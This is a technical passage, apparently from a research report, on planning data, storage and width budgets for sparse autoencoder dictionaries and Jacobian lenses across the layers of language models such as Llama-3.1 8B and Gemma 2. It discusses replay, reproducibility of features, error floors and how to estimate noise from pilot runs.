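An activation in Llama-3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates and takes up 8 KiB at two bytes per coordinate. Storing 1.28 billion activations takes 9.54 TiB, whether they are all fresh activations for training one layer's dictionary or 40 million from each of the 32 layers. With a fixed amount of disk space, storing more activations for one layer therefore leaves less room for the others, even when the layers share forward passes.

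Replay reduces storage more than computation when a project covers many layers. Suppose producing the activations takes three times as much compute as training one dictionary, which is within the range of the Pythia totals given earlier. For a single layer, using each activation 16 times instead of once cuts total compute by 70%. For 32 layers that share their forward passes, it cuts the total by only 8%, because the project still must train 32 dictionaries.

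When weights and costs are equal, the power-law allocation rule gives each layer data in proportion to $B_\ell^{1/(1+\beta)}$, which is about $B_\ell^{0.68}$ for $\beta = 0.477$. Here the error depends on presentations as well as unique activations, but the rule still applies if the project has a fixed total of each. Doubling both $U$ and $N$ doubles $N_{\text{eff}}$, and the amount that one more stored activation or presentation adds to $N_{\text{eff}}$ depends only on how often the buffer is replayed. The best plan is then to replay every layer's buffer the same number of times and divide both totals among the layers in proportion to $B_\ell^{0.68}$. This is our extension of the rule, and it assumes equal widths and the same $R^*$ at every layer.

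Suppose we store 1.28 billion activations in total, use each one 16 times, and train a 32k dictionary at each of 32 layers. Suppose also that $B$ is 0.44 at half of the layers and 0.88 at the others. The best division stores about 31 million activations at each layer with the lower $B$ and 49 million at each layer with the higher $B$. This raises the average EV by only 0.0007 compared with storing 40 million at every layer. Doubling the storage and presentations at every layer would raise it by about 0.010. If $B$ were sixteen times as large at half of the layers as at the rest, the best division would cut the error that data can remove by 17%, but nobody has reported differences that large for dictionaries.

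Differences in dictionary width are a better-documented reason to give layers unequal storage. Suppose a project trains 16k dictionaries at the first 16 layers and 64k dictionaries at the last 16. If the layer 15 results hold at every layer, the narrow dictionaries need 20 million activations each and the wide ones need 80 million, for a total of 11.9 TiB. Giving every layer 80 million would take 19.1 TiB and add very little to the EV of the narrow dictionaries.

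Dictionaries at the same layer can share stored activations. Lieberum and colleagues stored activations partly so that they could train dictionaries with different sparsity levels on the same data. A layer therefore needs only enough storage for the dictionary that needs the most activations, usually the widest.

### Features that appear again

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues measured how feature reproducibility and reconstruction change with the amount of data. They trained four types of dictionary on 5 million, 25 million and 50 million activations and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. They used one layer per model: layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 17 of Qwen3-8B.

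To compare features, they paired each direction in the smaller-data dictionary with a different direction in the reference to maximize total similarity, once using encoder directions and once using decoder directions. A feature has an agreed counterpart if its partner is the same in both pairings. It is strictly matched if the cosine similarity is also above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder. The results below are for Gemma 2 2B. ReLU dictionaries set negative values to zero, while BatchTopK dictionaries keep only the largest values in each batch.

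| Type of dictionary | Activations | Agreed counterpart | Strictly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5M | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25M | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50M | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5M | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25M | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50M | 85.3% | 47.3% |

An agreed counterpart can still be a different feature. In one low-similarity pair, the direction from the 5-million dictionary responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while its counterpart responded to mathematical formatting and code. In a high-similarity pair, both directions responded to comparative words, such as those followed by "than".

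The share of strict matches was still rising at 50 million, so these results don't show how much data would be enough. There is also no second 500-million run for comparison. If two such runs with different random seeds matched on only 50% of features, a 28.9% match would be more than half of what is achievable.

In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched directions have the same index in both dictionaries (2782 in one pair). This would be extremely unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different random weights, so the runs probably shared a starting point. Agreement could be lower between runs whose starting weights come from different seeds.

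Ghosh and colleagues also leave unclear how they controlled the amount of training. They say they fixed the number of optimizer steps across budgets and used each selected activation once. With their batch size of 2,048, however, 500 million activations give about 244,000 steps, while 5 million give only about 2,400. To reach 244,000 steps with 5 million, they would have had to use about 20 activations per step or repeat each one about 100 times.

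Judging by their sparsity, the small runs appear to have trained for more than 2,400 steps. The sparsity penalty for ReLU dictionaries rises to its full value over the first 5,000 steps, so a run that stopped at 2,400 would have reached only about half the full penalty. At a width of 16k, the reference with the strongest penalty, 0.06, had 84 active directions per token, while the one with half that penalty had 271. The 5-million run with a penalty of 0.06 had 83, so it probably completed the rise. The budgets therefore seem to differ in batch size or repetition as well as in the number of unique activations, which could explain some of the difference in matched features.

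Ghosh and colleagues prove that dictionaries trained on a fixed fraction of the data and on all of it approach the same features as the dataset grows. The proof requires that training finds the best dictionary and that all dictionaries tied for best contain the same features. If two different sets of features reconstruct the activations equally well, training runs can find different sets no matter how much data they use.

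Reproducibility can vary greatly at the same sparsity. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares dictionaries trained from five random seeds at two additional layers in each of several models, with about 64 directions active per token. The average share of features that the seeds had in common ranged from about 6% to 71% across these models and layers. The cause could be the model, the layer or both, but a budget that gives reproducible features for one combination of model and layer may not do so for another.

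### Different metrics, different budgets

Ghosh and colleagues also scored their dictionaries on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. The table shows a BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with 65k directions and about 80 active per token. Loss recovered measures how much of the model's predictive ability remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activation, with a score of 0 for replacing the activation with zeros. Absorption occurs when other directions partly replace the one that should represent a concept. Automated interpretability tests whether a language model's description of a direction predicts when that direction is active. Sparse probing tests how well a single direction can identify a known concept.

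| Measure | 5M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered (higher is better) | 0.980 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.101 | 0.117 | 0.250 |
| Automated interpretability (higher is better) | 0.785 | 0.838 | 0.831 |
| Sparse probing (higher is better) | 0.793 | 0.739 | 0.731 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that reconstruction comes close to the reference with little data. The scores are close, but their scale hides some of the difference. The dictionary fails to recover 0.020 of the loss at 5 million activations and 0.010 at 500 million, so the smaller budget does twice as much damage to the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues warn that even poor reconstructions score well on this scale, because the baseline of replacing activations with zeros is so harmful. Their largest GPT-4 dictionary recovered 98.2% of the loss, but with its reconstructions the model predicted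 text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

At 50 million activations, the unrecovered loss is 0.013, or 30% above the reference. A tenth of the data is therefore a reasonable choice for a project that can accept that increase.

More data worsens absorption in this example. Koriagin and colleagues also found that absorption increased with buffer size for their 32k and 64k dictionaries. Researchers who chose a budget to minimise absorption would therefore collect less data than those who wanted better reconstruction, even though extra data also reveals rarer features.

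Koriagin and colleagues compared how large a buffer several measures needed to come close to their best values, with 640 million presentations. For the 32k dictionary, sparse probing needed 20 million activations, EV and absorption 40 million, reconstruction error 80 million, and automated interpretability 160 million. EV is a rescaled version of reconstruction error, but the two needed different buffers because the cutoff for EV was a fixed 0.005, while the cutoff for the other measures was 5% of their observed range. The definition of "close enough" can therefore change the recommended budget by a factor of two even when the measurements are the same.

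Which activations a project keeps also matters. Ghosh and colleagues tried selecting activations that were as far apart as possible instead of choosing them at random. In Gemma 2 2B, the 5 million activations selected this way were on average 29% larger in magnitude than those in the full data. The method improved automated interpretability in 79% of comparisons across all their models and budgets, but it made reconstruction worse. For the dictionary in the table, loss recovered at 5 million activations fell from 0.980 to 0.954. Random selection is safer for comparing layers, since selecting for distance could change the data differently at different depths.

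### Training tokens and width

Earlier researchers measured training length without separating new activations from repeats. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the dictionary's width. A dictionary eight times as wide would then need 3.5 to 3.9 times as many tokens. Koriagin and colleagues found that, at 1.28 billion presentations, a dictionary eight times as wide needed eight times as many *unique* activations.

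These findings can both be right, because one describes how long to train and the other how much to store. Gao and colleagues expected their trend to break down eventually, because if tokens kept growing more slowly than width, each direction in a very wide dictionary would receive almost no training. Their fits are also noisy because they tried only widely spaced learning rates.

Training length in large public collections has mostly been set by width or kept constant. Lieberum and colleagues trained *Gemma Scope* on the width-based schedule described earlier. Alibaba Cloud reports training *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven Qwen models, on 0.5 billion tokens. The table compares these collections with the largest dictionary from Gao and colleagues.

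| Dictionary | Width | Training tokens | Tokens per direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | 16K | 4 billion | 244,000 |
| *Gemma Scope* | 131K | 8 billion | 61,000 |
| *Gemma Scope* | 1M | 16 billion | 15,000 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 32K | 0.5 billion | 15,000 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | 128K | 0.5 billion | 3,800 |
| GPT-4 | 16M | 40 billion | 2,400 |

In *Gemma Scope*, the widest dictionaries have 64 times as many directions as the narrowest but were trained on only four times as many tokens. Based on the trend for GPT-2 small, they would need about twelve times as many tokens as the narrowest. If that trend also holds for Gemma, moving tokens from narrow dictionaries to wide ones would probably have helped more than moving them between layers.

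The narrow dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* could probably have used much less storage. If we extend the law from Koriagin and colleagues to 4 billion presentations at a width of 16k, about 65 million unique activations, a sixtieth of the 4 billion used, would bring the EV within 0.005 of its value for fresh data. This estimate is rough because it goes well beyond the longest training they tested and applies results from a Llama model to Gemma. The same stored activations also had to serve wider dictionaries, which need more.

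*Qwen-Scope*, by contrast, may train its widest dictionaries on too little data. In the Llama experiments, raising presentations from 640 million to 1.28 billion improved the best EV by 0.009 for a 128k dictionary, but by only 0.001 for 16k and 32k. So a 128k dictionary trained on 0.5 billion tokens could still be improving when training stops, though the models and sparsity levels differ.

### Layers in released collections

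Newer collections continue to treat most layers alike. In *Llama Scope* (2024), He, Shu and colleagues trained 256 dictionaries for Llama-3.1 8B, using two widths at four places in each of the 32 layers. The learning rate and the form of the schedule were the same throughout. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) provides dictionaries for every layer of two smaller Qwen3 models but only for layers 0 to 8 of Qwen3-8B, so most layers of the largest model get no data.

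*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) largely kept the training method of the first *Gemma Scope*. It includes dictionaries with 16k and 256k directions at every layer of five Gemma 3 models, but dictionaries with a million directions at only four depths in each model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes of data for the project, roughly five times as much as for the first collection. At this scale, a modest reduction in the number of activations per layer would save petabytes of storage.

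One part of *Gemma Scope 2*, the dictionaries that cover several layers at once, allows for differences between layers. McDougall and colleagues found that the number of active directions in these dictionaries rose through the network and fell near the end, so they avoided a method that would have forced the same number at every layer. This suggests that layers differ in how many directions they need at once. That could also affect how much data they need, although the number of directions and the amount of data are different quantities.

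The collection also includes repeat runs with different random seeds at the four selected depths, for one combination of width and sparsity in each model. Researchers could use them to compare how reproducible features are at different depths without training new dictionaries. If the share of features that match across seeds were much lower at one depth, that layer would be a good place to test whether more activations help.

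## Can more data repair the layers that dictionaries reconstruct worst?

A dictionary can reconstruct a layer badly because it trained on too few activations, because it has too few directions, or because sparse sums of directions fit the shape of that layer's activations poorly. More data addresses only the first problem, and the size of the reconstruction error does not show which problem a layer has.

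### Three parts of the error

The law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted at layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B has a separate term for each cause. Written for unexplained variance, in the same units as before, it is

$$1-\mathrm{EV} = \underbrace{0.240}_{\text{floor}} + \underbrace{0.328\,D^{-0.486}}_{\text{width}} + \underbrace{0.440\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-0.477}}_{\text{data}}.$$

For the replayed 32k dictionary in the earlier example, the three terms are 0.240, 0.061 and 0.024. Unlimited data would remove only the last, about 7% of the error. The other two terms together correspond to the floor in the allocation formula, which assumes a fixed width.

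Under the law, more data would not close the gap between layers 15 and 5. At layer 15 with 1.28 billion presentations, the data term is about 0.015, so unlimited data would raise the best EV from 0.681 to about 0.696, still below the 0.713 at layer 5.

The floor depends on how many directions can be active at once. With 640 million presentations, a dictionary with about 100 active directions reached an EV of 0.763 at layer 15, above the limit of 0.760 that the law fitted with 32 active directions gives for unlimited width and data. The denser dictionary was also a different type (JumpReLU, which learns a threshold for each direction), so sparsity may not explain the whole difference.

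### Width scaling at every layer

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra width helps at each depth, using 844 *Gemma Scope* dictionaries that cover all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B. They divided the squared reconstruction error by the activation's squared size, then averaged over tokens after dropping the top and bottom 5%. In both models, this error rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle, dips, and rises sharply at the very end.

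In the curve fitted at each layer, error falls as $D^{-\alpha}$ for a given number of active directions, where $D$ is the dictionary's width. The exponent $\alpha$ starts high at the input, falls to a low in the middle layers, peaks about five sixths of the way through, and is low again at the end. At three layers of the 2B model, it ranges from 0.23 to 0.12, so quadrupling the width cuts the error by 27% at the most responsive of these layers and by 15% at the least.

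Most layers share only two dictionary widths, too few to estimate a floor. Three layers of each model have dictionaries in more widths, so Zaher and colleagues could also fit a floor there. With the floor included, the exponents at the three 2B layers are almost equal, at 0.38 to 0.40. The error above the floor therefore shrinks at nearly the same rate at all three, and the layers differ mainly in how much of their error is floor.

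We can estimate that share from the exponents. At the least responsive layer, set the removable error at a width of 16k to 1. At four times the width it is $4^{-0.40}=0.574$. The total error falls by a factor of $4^{-0.12}=0.847$, so the floor $F$ satisfies

$$\frac{F+0.574}{F+1}=0.847, \qquad F\approx1.8.$$

The floor is then about 64% of the error at a width of 16k. The same calculation gives about 33% for the most responsive layer.

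### Intrinsic dimension and curvature

Zaher and colleagues relate these differences to the shape of the activation cloud at each layer. The cloud's intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a position within a small region of it. A crumpled sheet of paper, for example, sits in three-dimensional space but has an intrinsic dimension of 2. Zaher and colleagues estimate the cloud's intrinsic dimension by comparing each activation's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The two distances become more similar as the dimension grows.

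Curvature measures how quickly the cloud of activations bends away from a flat surface. Around each activation, they fit the best flat surface of the estimated dimension to the 30 nearest neighbours and calculate the share of the local variance that lies outside it. They then repeat this with 200 neighbours. The share grows if the cloud bends and stays about the same if it is flat. The curvature score is the average increase over the layer.

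Both properties should make a layer harder for a sparse dictionary to reconstruct. With more dimensions, the dictionary needs more directions to cover the same region. With curvature, the fit gets worse because combinations of a few directions form a flat space, which deviates from a curved surface.

To test the connection, Zaher and colleagues hid a block of consecutive layers, fitted a formula to the rest, and predicted the hidden exponents. They also left the layer on either side of each block out of the fit, so that the predictions could not rely on close neighbours. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average exponent, and negative for worse ones.

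| Predictor | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, straight line | −1.05 | −1.81 |
| Depth, cubic curve | −0.29 | 0.18 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Curvature | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Intrinsic dimension and curvature | 0.83 | 0.96 |

A formula fitted to one model also predicted the other's exponents well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.92. However, the comparison puts depth at a disadvantage, because a depth curve has to extend across the held-out block without measurements from it, whereas the shape of the activations is measured there. After a flexible depth curve was fitted to all the layers, the shape measures could not predict the small differences that remained. Shape and depth change together in these models, so the data cannot fully separate them.

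### Shapes with known geometry

Zaher and colleagues therefore built 150 artificial point clouds in 128-dimensional space. They varied the intrinsic dimension from 4 to 16 and chose the amount of bending independently, leaving thirteen clouds exactly flat. They then trained dictionaries of five widths, from 256 to 4,096, all with 32 active directions and the same stopping rule. Every training step used new points, so distinct examples never ran short.

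Intrinsic dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, and curvature alone for 9%. Curvature accounted for 51% of the variation in the error left at the largest width, and intrinsic dimension for 23%. The dictionaries reconstructed the flat clouds almost perfectly, with errors below 0.00002, but their errors were 0.0006 to 0.004 on even the least curved of the other clouds.

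These percentages exclude clouds with six or fewer dimensions. A surface of dimension $d$ has $d$ flat directions and can bend into at most $d(d+1)/2$ more. For $d=6$ the total is at most 27, so 32 active directions can cover them all. For $d=7$ the maximum rises to 35, so 32 active directions leave some of the bending unexplained. Allowing more active directions should therefore help most at curved layers if their dimension is low.

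In both Gemma models, the floor was higher at layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension. Floors were fitted at only three layers per model, which is very little evidence, but randomly ordered floors would match this pattern in both models only 1 time in 36.

These apparent floors could be extremely slow declines. In principle, a dictionary with a direction close to every possible activation could reconstruct each one with a single active direction, however curved the set of activations is. But the intrinsic dimension at the six layers is about 15 to 26, and halving the gaps between neighbouring directions in $d$ dimensions takes $2^d$ times as many directions, which is about 33,000 times as many for 15 dimensions and 67 million times as many for 26. Whether the floors are permanent therefore makes little difference to anyone planning a project.

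### Width is not data

Zaher and colleagues compared dictionaries of different widths, so their results do not show how error changes when a dictionary of fixed width is trained on more activations. The number of training tokens also varied with width in the *Gemma Scope* schedule, and Zaher and colleagues estimate that the widest dictionaries got only about a quarter of the 60 billion tokens needed.

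Too little training can make reconstruction error look as if it has reached a floor. In the Llama experiments by Koriagin and colleagues, increasing the dictionary from 16k to 128k directions raised the best EV by 0.034 with 128 million presentations and by 0.067 with 1.28 billion. If we fit a power law with no floor to the unexplained variance, the width exponent is 0.05 for the short runs and 0.10 for the long ones. So a low exponent does not prove that a layer is hard to reconstruct. *Gemma Scope* trained its dictionaries for even longer, which should reduce the problem, but its schedule could still distort the comparison between layers if some need more training than others.

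More tokens or better training settings might repair layers 0 and 1 of the 9B model. At these layers, with 50 active directions, the 128k dictionary had a higher error than the 16k one. A wide dictionary can always match a narrow one by leaving its extra directions unused, so the higher error must come from inadequate training rather than from width or a floor on the error.

### Which layer is worst?

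Published rankings of how well dictionaries reconstruct each layer differ, even for the same model. The table gives the fraction of variance unexplained at an early, a middle and a late layer. The figures for released collections come from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, which scored the collections on Wikipedia text.

| Dictionaries | Activations scored | Early | Middle | Late |
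|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koriagin and colleagues, Llama-3.1 8B, layers 5, 15, 25 | Web text | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| *Llama Scope*, Llama-3.1 8B, layers 6, 16, 27 | No start tokens | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| *Gemma Scope*, Gemma 2 9B, layers 9, 21, 35 | No start tokens | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Same | Largest direction also left out | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| *Qwen-Scope*, Qwen3-8B, layers 7, 18, 30 | All | 1.02 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
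| Same | Extreme activations removed | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

For Qwen3-8B, removing 0.8% of the activations moves the early layer from the worst reconstructed to the best. Alibaba Cloud had left extreme activations out of training, so the dictionaries never learned to reconstruct them. For Gemma 2 9B, leaving out the direction with the most variance moves the middle layer from nearly the best reconstructed to the worst. The corrected rankings for both models agree with the peak that Zaher and colleagues found near the middle of the network.

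The two Llama rankings still conflict. Both sets of dictionaries have 32k directions, with about 30 active at a time, but the middle layer is the worst in one set and the best in the other. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number leaves the unexplained fraction unchanged, so simple normalisation cannot explain the conflict. Rescaling each token separately could change the ranking, since it gives more weight to tokens with small activations. Leaving out the largest direction preserves the *Llama Scope* ranking, so that direction does not explain the conflict either. The two sets also differ in test text and training method, and their layers do not match exactly. Scoring both sets on the same activations would show how much of the conflict comes from measurement.

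Image generators show a much steeper trend. *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries at five layers of two diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise. Each dictionary had 18,432 directions and was trained on about 410 million activations. The results below are for dictionaries with 64 active directions and an offset that started at the average activation. A direction counts as in use if it was active at least once in the last 256,000 training tokens.

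| Layer | SANA-Sprint, EV | Directions in use | Nitro-1-PixArt, EV | Directions in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 35% | 0.9997 | 7% |
| 8 | 0.981 | 97% | 0.986 | 96% |
| 14 | 0.965 | 99.8% | 0.973 | 96% |
| 20 | 0.909 | 100% | 0.962 | 99.9% |
| 26 | 0.854 | 100% | 0.945 | 100% |

Layer 2 does not seem to need more directions. Starting from a different kind of average raised the share of directions in use for SANA-Sprint from 35% to 98%, but EV stayed at 0.996. The dictionaries at layer 26 use every direction and still reconstruct worst, which could mean too few directions, too little data or a high error floor. Xu and colleagues varied neither width nor data, so their results cannot separate these explanations.

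The early layers' scores may also be inflated, because Xu and colleagues calculate variance around a single average for all coordinates. If some coordinates are always large and others always small, those fixed differences count as variance, and the dictionary's offset can reproduce them without using any directions.

### A few very large activations

In many language models, a few tokens, often the first in a text, have activations far larger than the rest. These activations can place most of a layer's variance along a single direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that this direction holds 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. A dictionary that reproduces it gets a high score even if it reconstructs the other directions poorly. On Qwen-2.5-7B, dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside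 the dominant direction unexplained.

The large activations also cause the features ranked most important to differ between training runs. A dictionary can reconstruct the dominant direction equally well with one matching feature or with several partly aligned features whose other components cancel out. Most sparsity rules make neither option more likely, so each run learns a different set. Removing these features has large effects, so they rank as the most important.

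The remedy is to subtract the dominant direction before training and add it back to the reconstruction afterwards. The table shows the effect at three layers of the 24-layer model Pythia-1.4B, using the same 5 million activations before and after this change. A feature counts as shared if the other run has a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

| | Layer 3 | Layer 12 | Layer 23 |
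|---|---|---|---|
| Variance along the dominant direction | 94% | 93% | 11% |
| 50 most important features shared, before | 14% | 8% | 96% |
| 50 most important features shared, after | 68% | 92% | 92% |
| All features shared, before | 30% | 63% | 65% |
| All features shared, after | 23% | 62% | 64% |

A researcher who judged by the important features alone might have sent more data to layers 3 and 12, even though most of the disagreement came from how the dictionary handled one direction. The remedy also reduced reconstruction error outside the dominant direction, by about a third for Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% for the other models.

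Agreement across the whole dictionary did not improve, and at layer 3 it remained far lower than at the other two layers. Each row compares only two runs, but too little data is a plausible cause of the low agreement at layer 3. The Llama experiments' rule of roughly 1,200 unique activations per direction would require about 10 million here, twice the number used.

### Telling the causes apart

We can find out what limits a particular layer by changing one thing at a time and retraining the dictionary. The scores should exclude extreme activations and any dominant direction, or they will mostly reflect how well the dictionary handles those. The table applies this method to layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, with the 32k dictionary from the start of this section. The first two rows are predictions from the fitted law, and the last uses measured scores for two types of dictionary.

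| Change | Fall in unexplained variance | A large fall suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the unique activations and presentations | 0.007 | Too little data |
| Twice the directions | 0.016 | Too few directions |
| About 100 active directions instead of 32 | 0.083 | A floor set by sparsity |

More data would help least at this layer. If doubling the data does help at other layers, another run should make twice as many passes over the original stored activations. If that run improves the dictionary by the same amount, the dictionary needed longer training, which takes no extra storage.

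A wider dictionary needs more data, so doubling the width alone can fail to help. A run that doubles both width and data tests whether this is the cause. If neither change helps, alone or together, the layer's error is probably close to its minimum for the current number of active directions, and the remaining options are to raise that number or accept the error.

Two precautions make the results easier to trust. The smaller samples should come from the same range of text as the larger ones. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* does this by keeping a fixed percentage of every fresh batch of activations instead of stopping early. The project should also repeat the baseline with a new random seed, because a fall of 0.007 means little if changing only the seed can shift the result by as much.

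If a project replays stored activations, it can run a check that takes less compute, which is to compare the dictionary's reconstruction error on those activations with its error on new ones from the same kind of text. If the error is much lower on the stored activations, the dictionary has overfitted, and more unique activations should help. If the error is equally high on both, more data is unlikely to repair the layer.

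## How can an allocation be planned from a small pilot?

The allocation formulas need each layer's noise, floor and cost, which a researcher does not know before fitting anything. A small pilot can supply rough values. But it uses part of the budget, and rough values can lead to a worse division than an equal split. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the goal (lowest total error, lowest worst error or best single layer), a common unit of error, and a weight for each layer.
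2. List the costs that layers share and the costs that each layer adds. If nearly all costs are shared and no layer has a very low weight, use every prompt at every layer and go to step 6.
3. Run a pilot on the same prompts at every layer, and time each stage.
4. Estimate each layer's noise and, for trained tools, its floor.
5. Compute the allocation, and move it towards an equal split if the estimates are poor.
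6. Spend the budget in rounds. After each round, compare the error on held-out data with the prediction, and stop when more data would make too little difference.

Most J-lens and probe projects can skip steps 3 to 5 because nearly all the work is shared across layers. They still need noise estimates to decide how many prompts are enough.

### Noise from split halves

For an average such as the J-lens matrix, we can estimate the error without knowing the true matrix. Divide the $n$ pilot prompts at random into two halves and average each half separately, giving matrices $A$ and $B$. Each has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/(n/2)$, and the two errors are independent, so they add:

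$$\mathbb{E}\lVert A-B\rVert^2 = \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{2\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The full lens, $(A+B)/2$, has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/n$. A quarter of the squared difference between $A$ and $B$ estimates this error, and multiplying that by $n$ estimates $\sigma^2$.

Calculating a relative error also requires the size of the true matrix. The fitted matrix is too large on average because its squared size includes the noise. Multiplying matching entries of $A$ and $B$ and adding the products estimates the true squared size without this bias, because the two halves' errors are independent and cancel on average. Dividing by the size of the fitted matrix instead would understate the relative error, most at the noisiest layers. In the earlier illustration, layer 4 had a relative error of 126% after 10 prompts, but this shortcut would give only about 78%.

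Splitting the pilot prompts into two halves takes no extra model runs. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a set of lens files for a 66-layer model with about 950 billion parameters, includes two lenses fitted on separate sets of 125 prompts, and their average. Each half took 18.6 hours on eight H200 GPUs. The documentation compares the halves by centred kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score that equals 1 for a perfect match, and reports a median of 0.997 across layers. CKA gives most weight to a matrix's strongest directions, so the weaker ones could still be noisy. Anyone with the files could calculate the noise coefficients directly from the squared difference between the halves at each layer.

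Splitting the pilot prompts into two groups once and comparing their estimates works well for a matrix whose error is spread over many entries. One split is nearly useless for a single number with normally distributed errors, because the squared difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation 1.4 times its mean. Saving separate averages for ten groups of prompts is better. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix at each of 32 layers, with four bytes per entry, these averages take about 20 GiB.

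### Why prompts are the sampling unit

The halves must contain different prompts, not different tokens from the same prompts. Suppose measurements at two positions in the same prompt have correlation $\rho$, and each measurement has variance $\tau^2$. The average over $n$ prompts with $m$ positions each has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{nm}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the correlation inflates the variance. With 128 positions per prompt and $\rho=0.05$, it is 7.35, so 12,800 positions from 100 prompts are equivalent to about 1,740 independent ones. Doubling the length of every prompt would raise this effective sample size by 7%, while doubling the number of prompts would double it.

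If we instead put half of each prompt's positions in $A$ and half in $B$, the variation between prompts cancels out of the difference. In this example, the estimated variance would be 7.7 times too small. The ranking of layers could also be wrong, because $\rho$ may vary with depth.

Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 matrices per model for their study of individual Jacobians, using eight positions in each of 96 prompts. If the correlation within a prompt were 0.3, these would be equivalent to about 248 independent matrices. The prompts came from 16 datasets, six from each, so prompts from the same dataset may be correlated too. Passages cut from one long document may also be correlated, so they should stay in the same half.

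### Fits at several sample sizes

Comparing split halves is less useful for trained tools. Two dictionaries trained on separate halves can differ because of their random starting weights, and comparing them does not reveal any bias they share. A better approach is to fit the tool at several sample sizes and measure its error on held-out activations each time. Repeating at least one size with new data and a new seed shows how noisy the measurements are.

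For the earlier curve $E=F+Bn^{-\beta}$, three sizes that double each time are enough to solve for all three unknowns:

$$2^\beta=\frac{E_1-E_2}{E_2-E_3}, \qquad F=E_3-\frac{E_2-E_3}{2^\beta-1}.$$

If the errors are 0.400, 0.360 and 0.332 at 5, 10 and 20 million activations, then $\beta$ is 0.51 and the floor is 0.267. If the last error were 0.335 instead, $\beta$ would be 0.68 and the floor 0.293. A change of 0.003 in one measurement would reduce the estimated removable error at 20 million activations from 0.065 to 0.042.

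Using the same $\beta$ at every layer makes the estimates much more stable. $B$ is then proportional to $E_1-E_3$, in which the floor cancels, and the same change alters this difference by only 4%. Koriagin and colleagues found that one exponent fitted dictionaries at three depths of Llama-3.1 8B, which gives some support for sharing $\beta$ across layers.

### More prompts or more vectors per prompt

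The random-projection shortcut described earlier starts each backward pass for the J-lens from a random vector instead of a single coordinate. Let $G_p$ be the exact Jacobian for prompt $p$, and let $z$ be a vector of $d$ random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$. The backward pass returns $G_p^\top z$, and multiplying $z$ by its transpose, $z^\top G_p$, gives the matrix $zz^\top G_p$. The average of $zz^\top$ over random draws of $z$ is the identity matrix, so the average of $zz^\top G_p$ is $G_p$.

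This is two-stage sampling, in which a survey draws groups first and then takes measurements within each group. Here the groups are prompts and the measurements are random vectors. With $n$ prompts and $k$ vectors for each, the variance and cost are

$$V=\frac1n\left(S_b^2+\frac{S_w^2}{k}\right), \qquad C=n(a+bk).$$

$S_b^2$ is the variance between prompts, $S_w^2$ is the variance that a single random vector adds within a prompt, $a$ is the compute needed per prompt, and $b$ is the compute needed per vector. *Q-WAM* (2026), which compresses robot-control models, estimates a related matrix with random vectors and reuses one forward pass for all of an input's backward passes. For the J-lens, $a$ is therefore mainly the compute for a forward pass, and $b$ is mainly that for a backward pass.

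Multiplying $V$ by $C$ removes $n$, which leaves

$$VC=aS_b^2+bS_w^2+bkS_b^2+\frac{aS_w^2}{k}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $k$ to zero gives the best number of vectors per prompt:

$$k^*=\frac{S_w}{S_b}\sqrt{\frac ab}, \qquad (VC)_{\min}=\left(S_b\sqrt a+S_w\sqrt b\right)^2.$$

The total budget affects the number of prompts but not $k^*$. Since all layers share the same vectors, a project that fits many layers should use the weighted sums of $S_b^2$ and $S_w^2$ across them.

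How to plan the allocation depends heavily on which error we want to reduce. For the whole matrix, a single sign vector adds variance $(d-1)\lVert G_p\rVert^2$, and a vector with Gaussian entries adds slightly more, $(d+1)\lVert G_p\rVert^2$. *ROAD* (2026), a method for training fast image generators, also favors signs, because Gaussian entries add another source of variation to its estimate of a Jacobian's total size.

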